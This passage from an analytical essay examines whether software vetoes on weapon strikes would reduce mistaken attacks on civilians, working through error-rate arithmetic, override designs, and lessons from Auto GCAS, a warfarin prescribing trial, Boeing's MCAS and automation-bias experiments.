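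Nobody knows p with any confidence. According to Democracy Now!'s *Damning New Report Shows U.S. Airstrikes* (2017), the coalition fighting ISIS acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. Khan and Gopal (2017) investigated on the ground for *The Uncounted* and found a rate of one in five. Neither rate is exactly p, because a strike that kills civilians near a real target can be lawful. Half of the harmful strikes Khan and Gopal found seemed to have no target nearby, and counting only those would suggest a p of roughly 10 percent in the three areas they studied.

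With the same s and f, about one veto in eleven would be right at the coalition's rate, compared with nearly two in three if p were 10 percent. An officer who trusts the official records could therefore consider the software a nuisance, while one who trusts the reporters could consider it necessary.

### Overrides and carelessness

These sums assume that every veto is final. If operators wrongly override a share o of the correct vetoes, the check stops only a share s·(1−o) of the mistaken strikes, and N·p·(1−s·(1−o)) still go ahead. In the example, if operators override half of the correct vetoes, 12 mistaken strikes go ahead instead of 4.

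Overrides also allow lawful strikes to go ahead. An operator who overrode half of all vetoes at random would allow about 25 of the 49 blocked lawful strikes, but also 8 mistaken ones. To do better, operators must be able to tell a false veto from a correct one. An operator who has learned that three in four vetoes are false will be tempted to assume the next one is false.

The sums also assume that people make as many mistakes as before. If they grow careless because a machine is checking them, p rises. Without the check, N·p mistaken strikes go ahead. With it, N·p′·(1−s) do, where p′ is the new error rate. The two are equal when p′ = p/(1−s), so in the example the gain disappears once the error rate reaches 10 percent, five times the old rate. If operators also override half of the correct vetoes, it disappears at 3.3 percent, about 1.7 times the old rate. At either point, the force still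 loses lawful strikes to false vetoes, with no overall reduction in mistaken strikes.

A fivefold rise in mistakes would be extreme, but the formula rests on the generous assumption that the machine catches new mistakes as often as old ones. That may be true if a crew stops looking for red crosses because the bomb does it for them, but probably not if the crew takes less care over whether a man with a shovel is a fighter. If the machine caught none of the additional mistakes, the gain would disappear once p reached 3.6 percent.

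### Errors that operator and machine share

The share of mistaken strikes that the check catches, s, is probably the most misleading number in such a calculation. It has to be measured on cases where a human has already made an error. A high score on a general collection of hospital photographs does not establish s, because a crew would have recognised many of those hospitals without help.

Some cases are hard for both people and software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on checking software, describes research by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams of programmers made correlated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee attributed such mistakes to inputs that are difficult for any team. In targeting, Devitt and colleagues list darkness, dust, cloud and infrared sensors among the reasons people fail to see a red cross, and all of these can cause software to miss it too.

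A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose software recognises 95 percent of protected sites in clear air and 20 percent in smoke. On a test collection with nine clear images for every smoky one, it scores 87.5 percent. But crews rarely make mistakes in clear air, so of 20 mistaken strikes, perhaps 4 happen in clear conditions and 16 in smoke. The software catches about 7 of the 20, so s is 35 percent.

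Breast-cancer screening provides measurements of this gap, because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers that screening did not find. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial AI system on old examinations from Norway. When they set it to flag the most suspicious 3 percent of examinations, it flagged 81.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found. It flagged only 19 percent of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed in the two years after a screening that had not found them. If those percentages applied to strikes, a veto would avert about 16 of 20 mistaken strikes at the first rate and about 4 at the second.

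That comparison is a little unfair to the software, since some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) tried to separate those cancers from ones missed through human error. Three radiologists re-read Swiss mammograms from women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones so that they would not expect cancer in every image. They judged that 37 of the 119 cancer cases in the analysis had shown something suspicious.

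A different AI system gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51 percent of those 37 but only 13 percent of the other 82, about the same share as in a reference group of women without cancer. So the AI seems to have flagged many visible signs that the original screening had not resolved, but at that threshold it was no help where experts could see nothing even in hindsight. The sample is small, and doctors had already sent 15 of the 37 women for further tests without finding the cancer, so not all of these were cases that a human had overlooked.

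An alarm can also go off for the wrong reason. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI gave 10 of them an intermediate or elevated risk score, but in 7 of those it marked the wrong part of the breast. A bomb that turned away for the wrong reason would still spare the hospital, but a pilot who checked what had triggered the veto and saw nothing there would probably override it.

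The pattern is similar outside medicine. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of people with language models on questions about AI safety. The people answered 62.5 percent correctly and one model 65.3 percent. The reported overlap implies that the model was right on about 80 percent of the questions the people got right, but only about 41 percent of those they got wrong.

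In the same comparison, errors by people and models were less correlated (0.41) than errors by two different models (0.60). Zero would mean no relationship, and 1 would mean that they always failed together. A machine may therefore be a better check on a human's decision than on another machine's.

Telling a machine to think differently from people does not seem to be enough to make it err differently. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction in forecasting and social-science tasks. Prompts that asked the model to correct for human errors, or to be contrarian, reversed this tendency in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

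### Bad information shared by both

An operator and a machine can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same source. *The Uncounted* describes how the coalition bombed Basim Razzo's house in Mosul and his brother's house next door in September 2015, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video that described the two homes as a car-bomb factory. A camera on the weapon would have shown two large houses with no emblem, and software that used the same intelligence would not have vetoed the strike.

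Many of the civilian deaths that Khan and Gopal documented seem to have come from flawed or outdated intelligence of this kind. That weakens the case for the veto based on their high estimate of p, because a check for protected symbols may be unable to catch a large share of those mistakes.

More checks do not help if they all contain the same mistake. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a program that analysed a satellite catalogue and checked its results with two calculations, which used different programming languages and data structures. The calculations matched on seven published counts, but three of the counts were wrong, one of them more than four times too high, because both calculations used the same wrong interpretation of the catalogue's status codes. In a strike, the planning software, the cockpit display and the bomb could all fail to identify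 a hospital because all three copied the same outdated no-strike list.

The paper's remedy is to list everything the supposedly separate checks share and compare each item with the original source. It adds that this is not enough, because the first attempt at a correction also misread two codes.

A veto is probably most useful when it draws on information that the people planning the attack did not have. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report about the 2026 school strike in Iran, attributes the strike to ageing databases and a missed note that the site was a school. Some targeting experts it quotes suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review. Public maps also contain errors, but they are less likely to contain the same errors as a military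 database.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. As a person's information overlaps more with the AI's, the two together do better than either alone in a narrower range of cases. If people treat overlapping advice as independent confirmation, weak AI can make their decisions worse. A crew could make this mistake by taking the lack of a veto as an independent second opinion that the target is clear.

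A military could estimate s by running the check on recorded sensor data and databases from past strikes that turned out to be mistaken. It would need to mix in lawful strikes to estimate f, much as the Swiss researchers mixed in normal mammograms. The result would still cover only discovered mistakes with surviving records.

### A different angle, a different result

Even careful estimates of s and f apply only to conditions like those of the test. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from images taken at an angle. When it was given images of several missiles from another sensor looking almost straight down, it was right about 25 percent of the time but still reported 90 percent confidence.

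The general who described the test blamed the training data, and better data might have fixed this case. For a veto, the false confidence is the more serious problem. A designer might set the software to block a strike only when it is at least 90 percent sure, expecting this to keep f low. But f could rise as soon as the aircraft changed its angle of approach, and the software's confidence score would not show it.

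*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability depends on the conditions and the user. A rifle that seldom jams in a forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps the sand out will have less trouble with it than a novice. The article uses this point against critics who call autonomous weapons unreliable in general, but it applies equally to any promise that a veto will catch 80 percent of mistakes. User skill also helps less with a veto, because in the last seconds of a bomb's fall nobody can correct for a sensor that performs badly in dust.

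### What a false veto costs

Counting strikes treats every error as equally harmful. In the worked example, the check does more good than harm only if the average mistaken strike is more than about three times as harmful as blocking the average lawful one (49 divided by 16). The general threshold for this ratio is (1−p)·f/(p·s).

Many false vetoes might do very little harm. A pilot who has time can circle, look again and attack ten minutes later. But if the target is a mortar firing at a platoon, soldiers can die in those ten minutes. Suppose that 5 of the 49 blocked strikes leave troops undefended and that two soldiers die each time, while each of the 16 mistaken strikes would have killed three civilians. The veto then causes 10 deaths and prevents 48. If s is really 19 percent, it prevents about 11, nearly the same number as it causes.

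Some people would reject a simple comparison of the number of lives lost, because soldiers carry weapons and accept some risk as part of their job, while the civilians would die at the hands of the force that ordered the strike. But a commander has a duty to the platoon, conscripts may not have accepted any risk, and the platoon may itself be defending a village. On balance, I think civilian deaths should get modest extra weight, but the soldiers' deaths still count. A veto also creates a practical danger, since troops who expect it to block guided bombs may call for ordinary artillery, which has no veto.

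An enemy can also raise f on purpose, for example by painting red crosses on military targets. If f rose to 25 percent, the check in the example would block 245 lawful strikes while stopping the same 16 mistaken ones. The enemy would probably choose to protect its most valuable equipment this way. Devitt and colleagues suggest new legal restrictions on deliberately causing such errors, but these would deter only an enemy that cares about the law.

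If designers make the check block strikes more readily, it will catch more mistakes but also raise more false alarms. In cancer screening, Hovda and colleagues' system caught 8 percent of interval cancers when it flagged 1 percent of examinations, and 38 percent when it flagged 10 percent. A force could accept many false alarms for a planned strike that can wait a day, and far fewer when troops are under fire. This fits the view of Devitt and colleagues that commanders need stronger evidence as the humanitarian risk rises, but may act on incomplete evidence when waiting is more dangerous.

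Hospitals are at particular risk in hurried attacks. The gunship in Kunduz was supporting troops on the ground, so a rule that relaxed the whole check in such cases could have switched the check off when it was most needed. A better rule would depend on how strong the evidence for the veto is. An exact match with a current no-strike list should rarely happen by chance, so it could still block the strike while troops are under fire. A blurred shape that might be a red cross could trigger only a warning.

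## Who has the last word when the machine says no

Suppose software blocks a strike and the crew is sure the software is wrong. The designers have to decide beforehand whether the crew can fire anyway.

No operator can get past a hard stop, however tired or angry. But it also stops an operator who is right to fire, such as a pilot who has just heard by radio that the enemy painted a red cross on an ammunition truck. An override lets that pilot fire, but also one who is mistaken and may be just as confident.

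Two pilots near Basra mistook orange recognition panels for rockets. If software had blocked them from firing, they could have justified an override by citing what their controller had told them. An override is useful when operators know something the software doesn't, but it defeats the purpose of the veto when they are only repeating the belief that led to the order.

Designers can try to separate these cases by making the override slow, asking for a reason, or requiring a second person to agree.

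### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin's design includes a detailed procedure of this kind. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a responsibility advisor that works alongside the ethical governor before and during a mission.

Before a mission, the operator logs in and picks one that a commander has already approved. The screen shows each of the mission's obligations to use force, followed by news stories about similar cases, and the operator has to accept the obligations one by one. The screen then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

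During the mission, the operator can intervene in two ways. The negative override is an ordinary stop command, which Arkin told Communications of the ACM is "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". It works immediately and needs neither a reason nor a second person. Only the positive override sets aside a veto, by letting the weapon fire after the governor has refused.

| The governor's decision | The operator's action | Result |
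|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | The weapon stays blocked |
| Do not fire | Positive override | The weapon can fire |
| Permission to fire | None | The weapon can fire |
| Permission to fire | Negative override | The weapon stays blocked |

In the design, an exclusive-or function produces these results by reversing the governor's decision whenever the operator intervenes. This could be dangerous if the operator presses the stop button just as the governor detects a hospital and withdraws its permission. The reversal would turn the refusal into permission to fire, unless the software also checked that two people had approved an override. Separate commands for stopping and overriding would be safer, with the stop command always taking priority.

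The positive override takes much longer. The screen lists every prohibition the attack would break and explains each one, with any expert opinions on similar cases. The operator can read the relevant laws of war and must tick off each prohibition separately. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then send separate coded messages in the right order. The advisor logs the override and sends a report to military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues also want the report to go to international authorities, which few armed forces are likely to accept.

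One proposal uses a lighter procedure for a weapon under an operator's direct control. The software shows a short warning about the rules the shot would break, and the operator pulls the trigger again to confirm. This is closer to a machine veto over a human order, but it is a much weaker check because the person who wanted to fire only has to repeat the decision.

Arkin and colleagues base the positive override on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that a leader may set aside the laws of war only when catastrophe is imminent, and must then bear the guilt. They write much less about another reason for an override, that the machine may be wrong. A soldier who overrides software that has mistaken red paint for an emblem breaks no law, but the procedure would still present the shot as a possible violation and report the soldier to lawyers.

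The paper adds that it may be wise to leave out the positive override, so that the system can only err by not firing. Leaving it out makes sense if an override is mainly for breaking the law in an emergency. It is harder to accept if false vetoes are as common as in the worked example with 1,000 strikes, where 49 lawful ones would stay blocked.

Requiring two people to approve an override helps only if the second person can disagree. One of the paper's scenarios re-enacts a video of an Apache helicopter firing on three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The attack killed two and wounded the third, and someone then told the pilot to kill the wounded man. A veto should block that shot. But if the instruction came from the pilot's immediate superior, that superior would also be the second person approving the override.

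It would be better to ask someone outside the attack who has different information. In Kunduz, an override request showing that the target was on the no-strike list could have alerted the staff at headquarters.

The paper reports no test of the override. Arkin's team had built only the part of the system that covers the steps before a mission. In the feasibility experiment, an experimenter posed as a new user and checked that the screens showed the right obligations and prohibitions for two scenarios. The team planned further experiments to find out whether the advice made people follow the law more closely.

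### When there are only seconds to decide

A soldier under attack would have no time for this procedure. Suppose the soldier needs ten seconds to read one explanation and tick it off, ten to reach a superior, and ten for the superior to read the same screen and confirm. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, so the override alone would have used half of it. A soldier facing a gunman across a street has much less time.

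If the military exempted self-defence from the veto, it could let through mistakes the veto should catch, because people sometimes wrongly believe they are defending themselves. The soldiers in Kunar and the gunship's crew in Kunduz both thought they were in danger, so an exemption might have allowed both attacks.

An uncrewed drone that is only protecting itself doesn't need a fast override, if Arkin and colleagues are right that a robot should value civilian lives above its own survival. It would still need one when protecting soldiers, which their paper also allows.

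In urgent cases, one person could override the veto quickly, with a review afterwards, while a strike that can wait would still need two people. Some operators would claim urgency when there was none, but reviewers could check their claims against the recorded video and radio traffic. Commanders could also approve certain overrides in advance, such as for a red cross they know is false. But when they approve an override, they can't see who will be standing next to the target when the weapon fires.

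### Insisting against a recorded refusal

Arkin hopes that reporting overrides to lawyers will discourage illegal attacks, and it probably would stop some. But it could also discourage justified overrides.

A sergeant may believe that a machine gun in a building is firing at the platoon, while the software in the sergeant's own weapon classifies the building as a clinic and blocks the shot. If the sergeant overrides the veto and kills patients, the record will show that the sergeant ignored a warning. If the sergeant accepts the veto and soldiers die, the record will show that the sergeant followed the system. A sergeant worried about an investigation therefore has a reason to accept the veto even when fairly sure that it is wrong.

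Overriding a correct veto could also be harder to live with. A soldier who ticked a box next to the words "medical facility" can't claim that nobody warned them, as many people who kill civilians by mistake can. This might make soldiers more careful or make them hesitate when they need to act, but Arkin's feasibility experiment did not examine either effect.

Reviewers could make the pressure less one-sided by examining the refusals that soldiers accepted as well as those they overrode. That would also reveal any false veto that had left a platoon without support. The override screen could include space for the soldier to record information the software lacked, such as a radio report. Otherwise, an investigator might see why the machine refused but not why the soldier overrode it.

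### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a machine veto on a weapon, with or without an override. But some machines can overrule people in other dangerous work. One is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in late 2014.

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may be disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. Auto GCAS constantly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs steeply and hands back control, as Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains. The designers intended it to act when the aircraft was within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits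 AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Pilots can cancel the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center also counts three F-22s as saved, but Lockheed considers only one of them a definite save. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded a warning at 1,540 feet above the sea, and the pilot pulled up before the system took control. It would be similarly hard to count the mistaken strikes that a veto had stopped, because some crews would have noticed a hospital in time without the veto.

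The engineers worked hard to avoid unnecessary interventions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe how pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the last moment that felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers used these flights to find how late the system had to intervene for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. In interviews with 15 test pilots, the main reason for trusting the system was its success in avoiding false alarms.

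AGCAS still intervened unnecessarily at times. A former member of a test squadron told Jaros (*In the Seat With AGCAS*, 2016) that the squadron had three nuisance activations in 1,000 flying hours, and that there were many early complaints about strafing, in which a pilot dives towards a ground target and fires the aircraft's gun. The system could pull the aircraft out of an attack the pilot wanted to make if the dive was slow and shallow, or very fast and steep. One pilot's recollections are only a rough guide to the rate across the fleet. But one of the system's first saves was also during a strafing attack, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, so the designers couldn't simply switch it off for strafing.

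Auto GCAS shows that pilots will accept a machine that takes over from them if it rarely does so without good reason. A weapon veto could copy its timing by waiting as long as possible for the operator to notice the mistake. It could also copy the two arrows on the pilot's display that move together as a takeover approaches. A similar cue would warn a crew that the software was close to blocking their strike and give them time to look again.

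A human override would work less well on a weapon than it does in Auto GCAS. An unconscious pilot can't cancel the system's manoeuvre, and a pilot alert enough to cancel it is fairly likely to be right, although a disoriented one may not be. A crew attacking the wrong building is awake and convinced that the building is the target, so it could cancel a correct veto as easily as a false one.

Auto GCAS also protects pilots from a danger they recognize and want to avoid, such as hitting a mountain. The crew in a mistaken strike doesn't believe it is attacking a hospital, and the people a veto would save are strangers on the ground. The trigger for Auto GCAS is also easier to measure, because hills stay where the map shows them and an enemy can't disguise a target as one. If the system interferes with an attack, the pilot usually has to make another pass, which could be serious for troops under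 fire but is often only a short delay.

The designers required, in order of priority, that the system not endanger the aircraft or pilot, not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. A weapon veto with the same ranking would place not interfering with a lawful attack above protecting a hospital. Pilots might like such a veto, but it would be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

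The Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found they included no flying hours, so nobody could calculate how often these crashes happened. He added the hours and used the result to argue for the system. A case for a weapon veto would need similar figures for all the strikes a force carries out, and CNA's collection of harmful incidents doesn't provide them.

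### A near hard stop on a dangerous drug pair

A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals tested how much harder it is to get past a block than a warning. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues published it in 2010. They studied prescriptions that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which greatly increases the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin.

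The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one, the ordering software blocked the combination unless the clinician confirmed through a deliberately inconvenient procedure that the patient needed it. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop", and HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* says clinicians had to phone the pharmacy to continue. The other group worked under the hospitals' usual practice, which HCPLive describes as an easily dismissed on-screen warning and Penn Medicine describes as an intervention by a pharmacist.

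After 111 of the block's 194 alerts, or 57.2 percent, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The same was true of 20 of 148 alerts, or 13.5 percent, in the comparison group. At that rate, only about 26 of the block's alerts would have ended without a reorder, so the block seems to have stopped about 85 additional orders.

The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the system "actually hurt people", by which he may have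 meant the delays themselves.

The 85 stopped orders and four delays should not be treated as equally important, because the trial measured whether clinicians reordered a drug, not how many cases of bleeding the block prevented. The board had first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical. Supporters of a weapon veto could be just as confident and overlook a similar harm.

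For weapons, the results suggest that advice alone may change few decisions, and that even having to make a phone call to override a refusal can make people give up on a correct order. The call went to a pharmacist, who has different expertise from the doctor and is not the doctor's boss. That seems a better model for a second opinion than a commander who may have ordered the strike.

The trial resembles a no-strike-list check more than a search for red crosses, because the hospital's software compared two drug names and didn't have to recognise anything in a picture. Doctors also broadly agreed that the combination was dangerous, although some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs. No enemy was trying to trigger the alert, and the researchers could find out which patients had waited and for how long.

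A military force whose machine veto blocked a lawful strike would often have trouble finding out what harm the delay had caused. It could hardly assign real strikes at random to a hard stop or a warning, but it could do so in exercises with actors and simulated weapons, and record how often crews overrode correct vetoes and accepted false ones. The trial also shows the value of an outside body that can end an experiment if it causes unexpected harm.

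### Boeing's MCAS

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS was supposed to compensate by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

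In October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. The MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times using switches on their control columns. Each time they stopped, the software could start again about five seconds later. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had experienced the same fault, cut off power to the motor that moved the tail surface, and landed safely.

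In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also cut the power. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made it very hard to adjust the tail with the manual wheel. The flight data suggest that they turned the power back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

Pilots could override MCAS in principle, but they had to recognise the problem and respond correctly within minutes, while other alarms were going off. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual before the first crash. A crew whose weapon can veto a decision to fire would need to know that the veto exists, what has triggered it and how to override it, and would need to practise overriding it.

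MCAS also shows what can happen when software keeps acting after people have corrected it. If a pilot overrides a veto because they know a red cross is false, the same cross should not block the next attempt. But a child entering the area should trigger a new veto. The software therefore has to record which evidence the pilot has rejected, so that one override doesn't turn off the whole check.

MCAS is a weaker comparison for a veto that only stops a weapon's release. A false reading would leave the bomb on the aircraft, which could endanger troops waiting for help but would not make the aircraft dive. A bomb that steers away from its target is more like MCAS, because a single bad reading could make it take a dangerous physical action. Its operator would have even less time to correct it than the pilots had. MCAS failed because of an ordinary fault, whereas a weapon's designers also have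 to expect an enemy to mislead the sensor.

Boeing's revised MCAS software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. Limiting repeated action would make sense for a weapon too, but switching off whenever sensors disagree might not, because an airliner can fly safely without MCAS, while a hospital could lose its last protection if the veto turned off. Two cameras may also disagree when neither is faulty, since an ordinary camera may show a painted red cross that a thermal camera can't see. If there is time, the software could block the strike until a person has looked at both images. For a bomb in its last seconds of flight, the designers would have to decide in advance whether one camera's image is enough to stop it.

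## How people behave when a machine checks their decisions

Even a crew that could override a mistaken veto may accept it, because people often follow a machine's output over their own evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Crews that expect software to catch their mistakes may also check targets less carefully, which researchers call complacency. Soldiers who leave the checking to software for years could lose the ability to do it themselves.

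There is no known trial of a machine veto on a weapon, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments with simulated targets and software that only gives advice.

### Robots that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone, first 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online.

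Each participant played 12 rounds. In each round, eight aerial photographs appeared for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its own answer. The participant could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

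The robot claimed to analyse the images, but it agreed with participants in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the correct answer. It told participants that it could be wrong, and the researchers never told them whether an answer was correct. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid blame by refusing to fire.

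| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98 percent of the time, so accuracy fell almost entirely in the rounds where it disagreed. The drop over all 12 rounds was probably about half as large as the drop in those rounds. *Study* (2024), UC Merced's news article about the research, puts final accuracy at about 50 percent without making this distinction clear.

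The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the online experiment, even a box-shaped machine that displayed its answers as text changed people's minds 65.1 percent of the time. A plain warning in a cockpit could probably have a similar influence.

Participants were less likely to change their answer after first judging the target to be civilian than after judging it to be an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues report this difference as model coefficients. If these are log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of changing an answer were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy" as after "civilian", and the odds of making a decision about firing that went against the first answer were more than twice as high. The researchers suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad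 advice to hold fire.

A veto only pushes people towards holding fire, and these participants were more easily swayed towards holding fire than towards firing. This tendency would help a crew about to bomb a hospital, but would also make a crew more likely to accept a false veto.

### What random advice can show

A robot that answers at random is a good test of how readily people defer to a machine, because its answers give them no reason to. It doesn't show what happens when the machine is competent. Suppose that a person is right in a fraction *a* of cases and a machine in a fraction *q*, that their errors are independent, and that the person adopts the machine's answer in a fraction *r* of their disagreements.

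Switching corrects an error in q(1−a) of cases, when the machine is right and the person is wrong, and creates one in a(1−q) of cases, when the reverse is true. The difference is q − a, so the person's final accuracy is a + r(q − a).

Someone who is right 72 percent of the time and defers to a machine in 60 percent of disagreements would fall to about 59 percent accuracy if the machine answered at random, and rise to about 83 percent if it were right 90 percent of the time. Deferring is harmful only when the machine is worse than the person at the kind of case being decided.

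A veto applies only after a human has decided to fire. In the earlier example of 1,000 strikes, the software issued 16 correct vetoes and 49 false ones. A crew that accepted two-thirds of these vetoes at random would call off about 11 mistaken strikes and 33 lawful ones. A real crew might do slightly better, because participants in both experiments were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

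The experiments may exaggerate how often a military crew would change its decision when a machine disagreed. Participants who changed their answer had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs. The crews in Kunduz and Kabul were much more confident. The task also depended on memory, so participants who doubted the robot could not look again, whereas a pilot with time can circle. Participants had only 12 rounds and no feedback, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing, but a crew that used a bad veto for months probably would.

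### Army cadets and the general public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, asking them to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants could check for themselves by looking at the wing's taper, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

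In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer, and participants could change theirs. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The adviser's answers were right or wrong at random. People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. By the same calculation, Holbrook's participants changed about 30 to 35 percent of their answers, so the gap between the studies is smaller than it first appears.

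Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's knowledge of AI and experience with it. People with the least background had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for those with a little more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Some of the advice was correct, however, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, and these percentages measure the advice's influence more directly than they measure bias.

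The best recent evidence on military participants comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where all the features were at least partly visible, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages also count rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the figures were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

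Both rates are far below those at which Holbrook's participants gave way. One likely reason is that people could compare the aircraft with a guide. If so, a screen that showed exactly what had triggered a veto would help a crew resist a false one.

The paper suggests that military education may have lowered the cadets' error rate, but says it can't prove this. West Point selects its students, and the public took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct during practice compared with 52 percent for the public. Adjusting for practice scores helps with the difference in skill but not with the other problems. The cadets were not tired or under fire when they took the survey.

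Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice from a machine. It occurred in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's. These figures are probably too high. The analysis is supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it includes 516 cadet rounds, almost as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent is about 519). In many of the apparent rejections, the cadet and the AI may have agreed from the start.

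Algorithm aversion still matters for a veto, since a crew that dislikes the software could override correct vetoes. The experiment does not establish how often this would happen.

### When no warning appears

The survey experiments tested what people do after a machine gives an answer. A veto system gives no answer most of the time, both when the area is clear and when the software has missed a hospital. Researchers call it an "error of omission" when a person fails to act because a machine raised no alarm. The experiment with the cadets could not detect such errors, because the cadets could change an answer only after receiving advice.

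Devices that help infantry avoid shooting their own side raise the same problem. Like identification friend or foe (IFF) systems in aircraft, they query a transponder. They display "friend" if it answers and "unknown" if it doesn't. Suppose a soldier queries 40 friendly soldiers, 30 enemies and 30 civilians, and four of the friendly transponders are broken. The device displays "unknown" for 64 people, 34 of whom are not enemies. A soldier who treats "unknown" as permission to fire would be wrong more than half the time.

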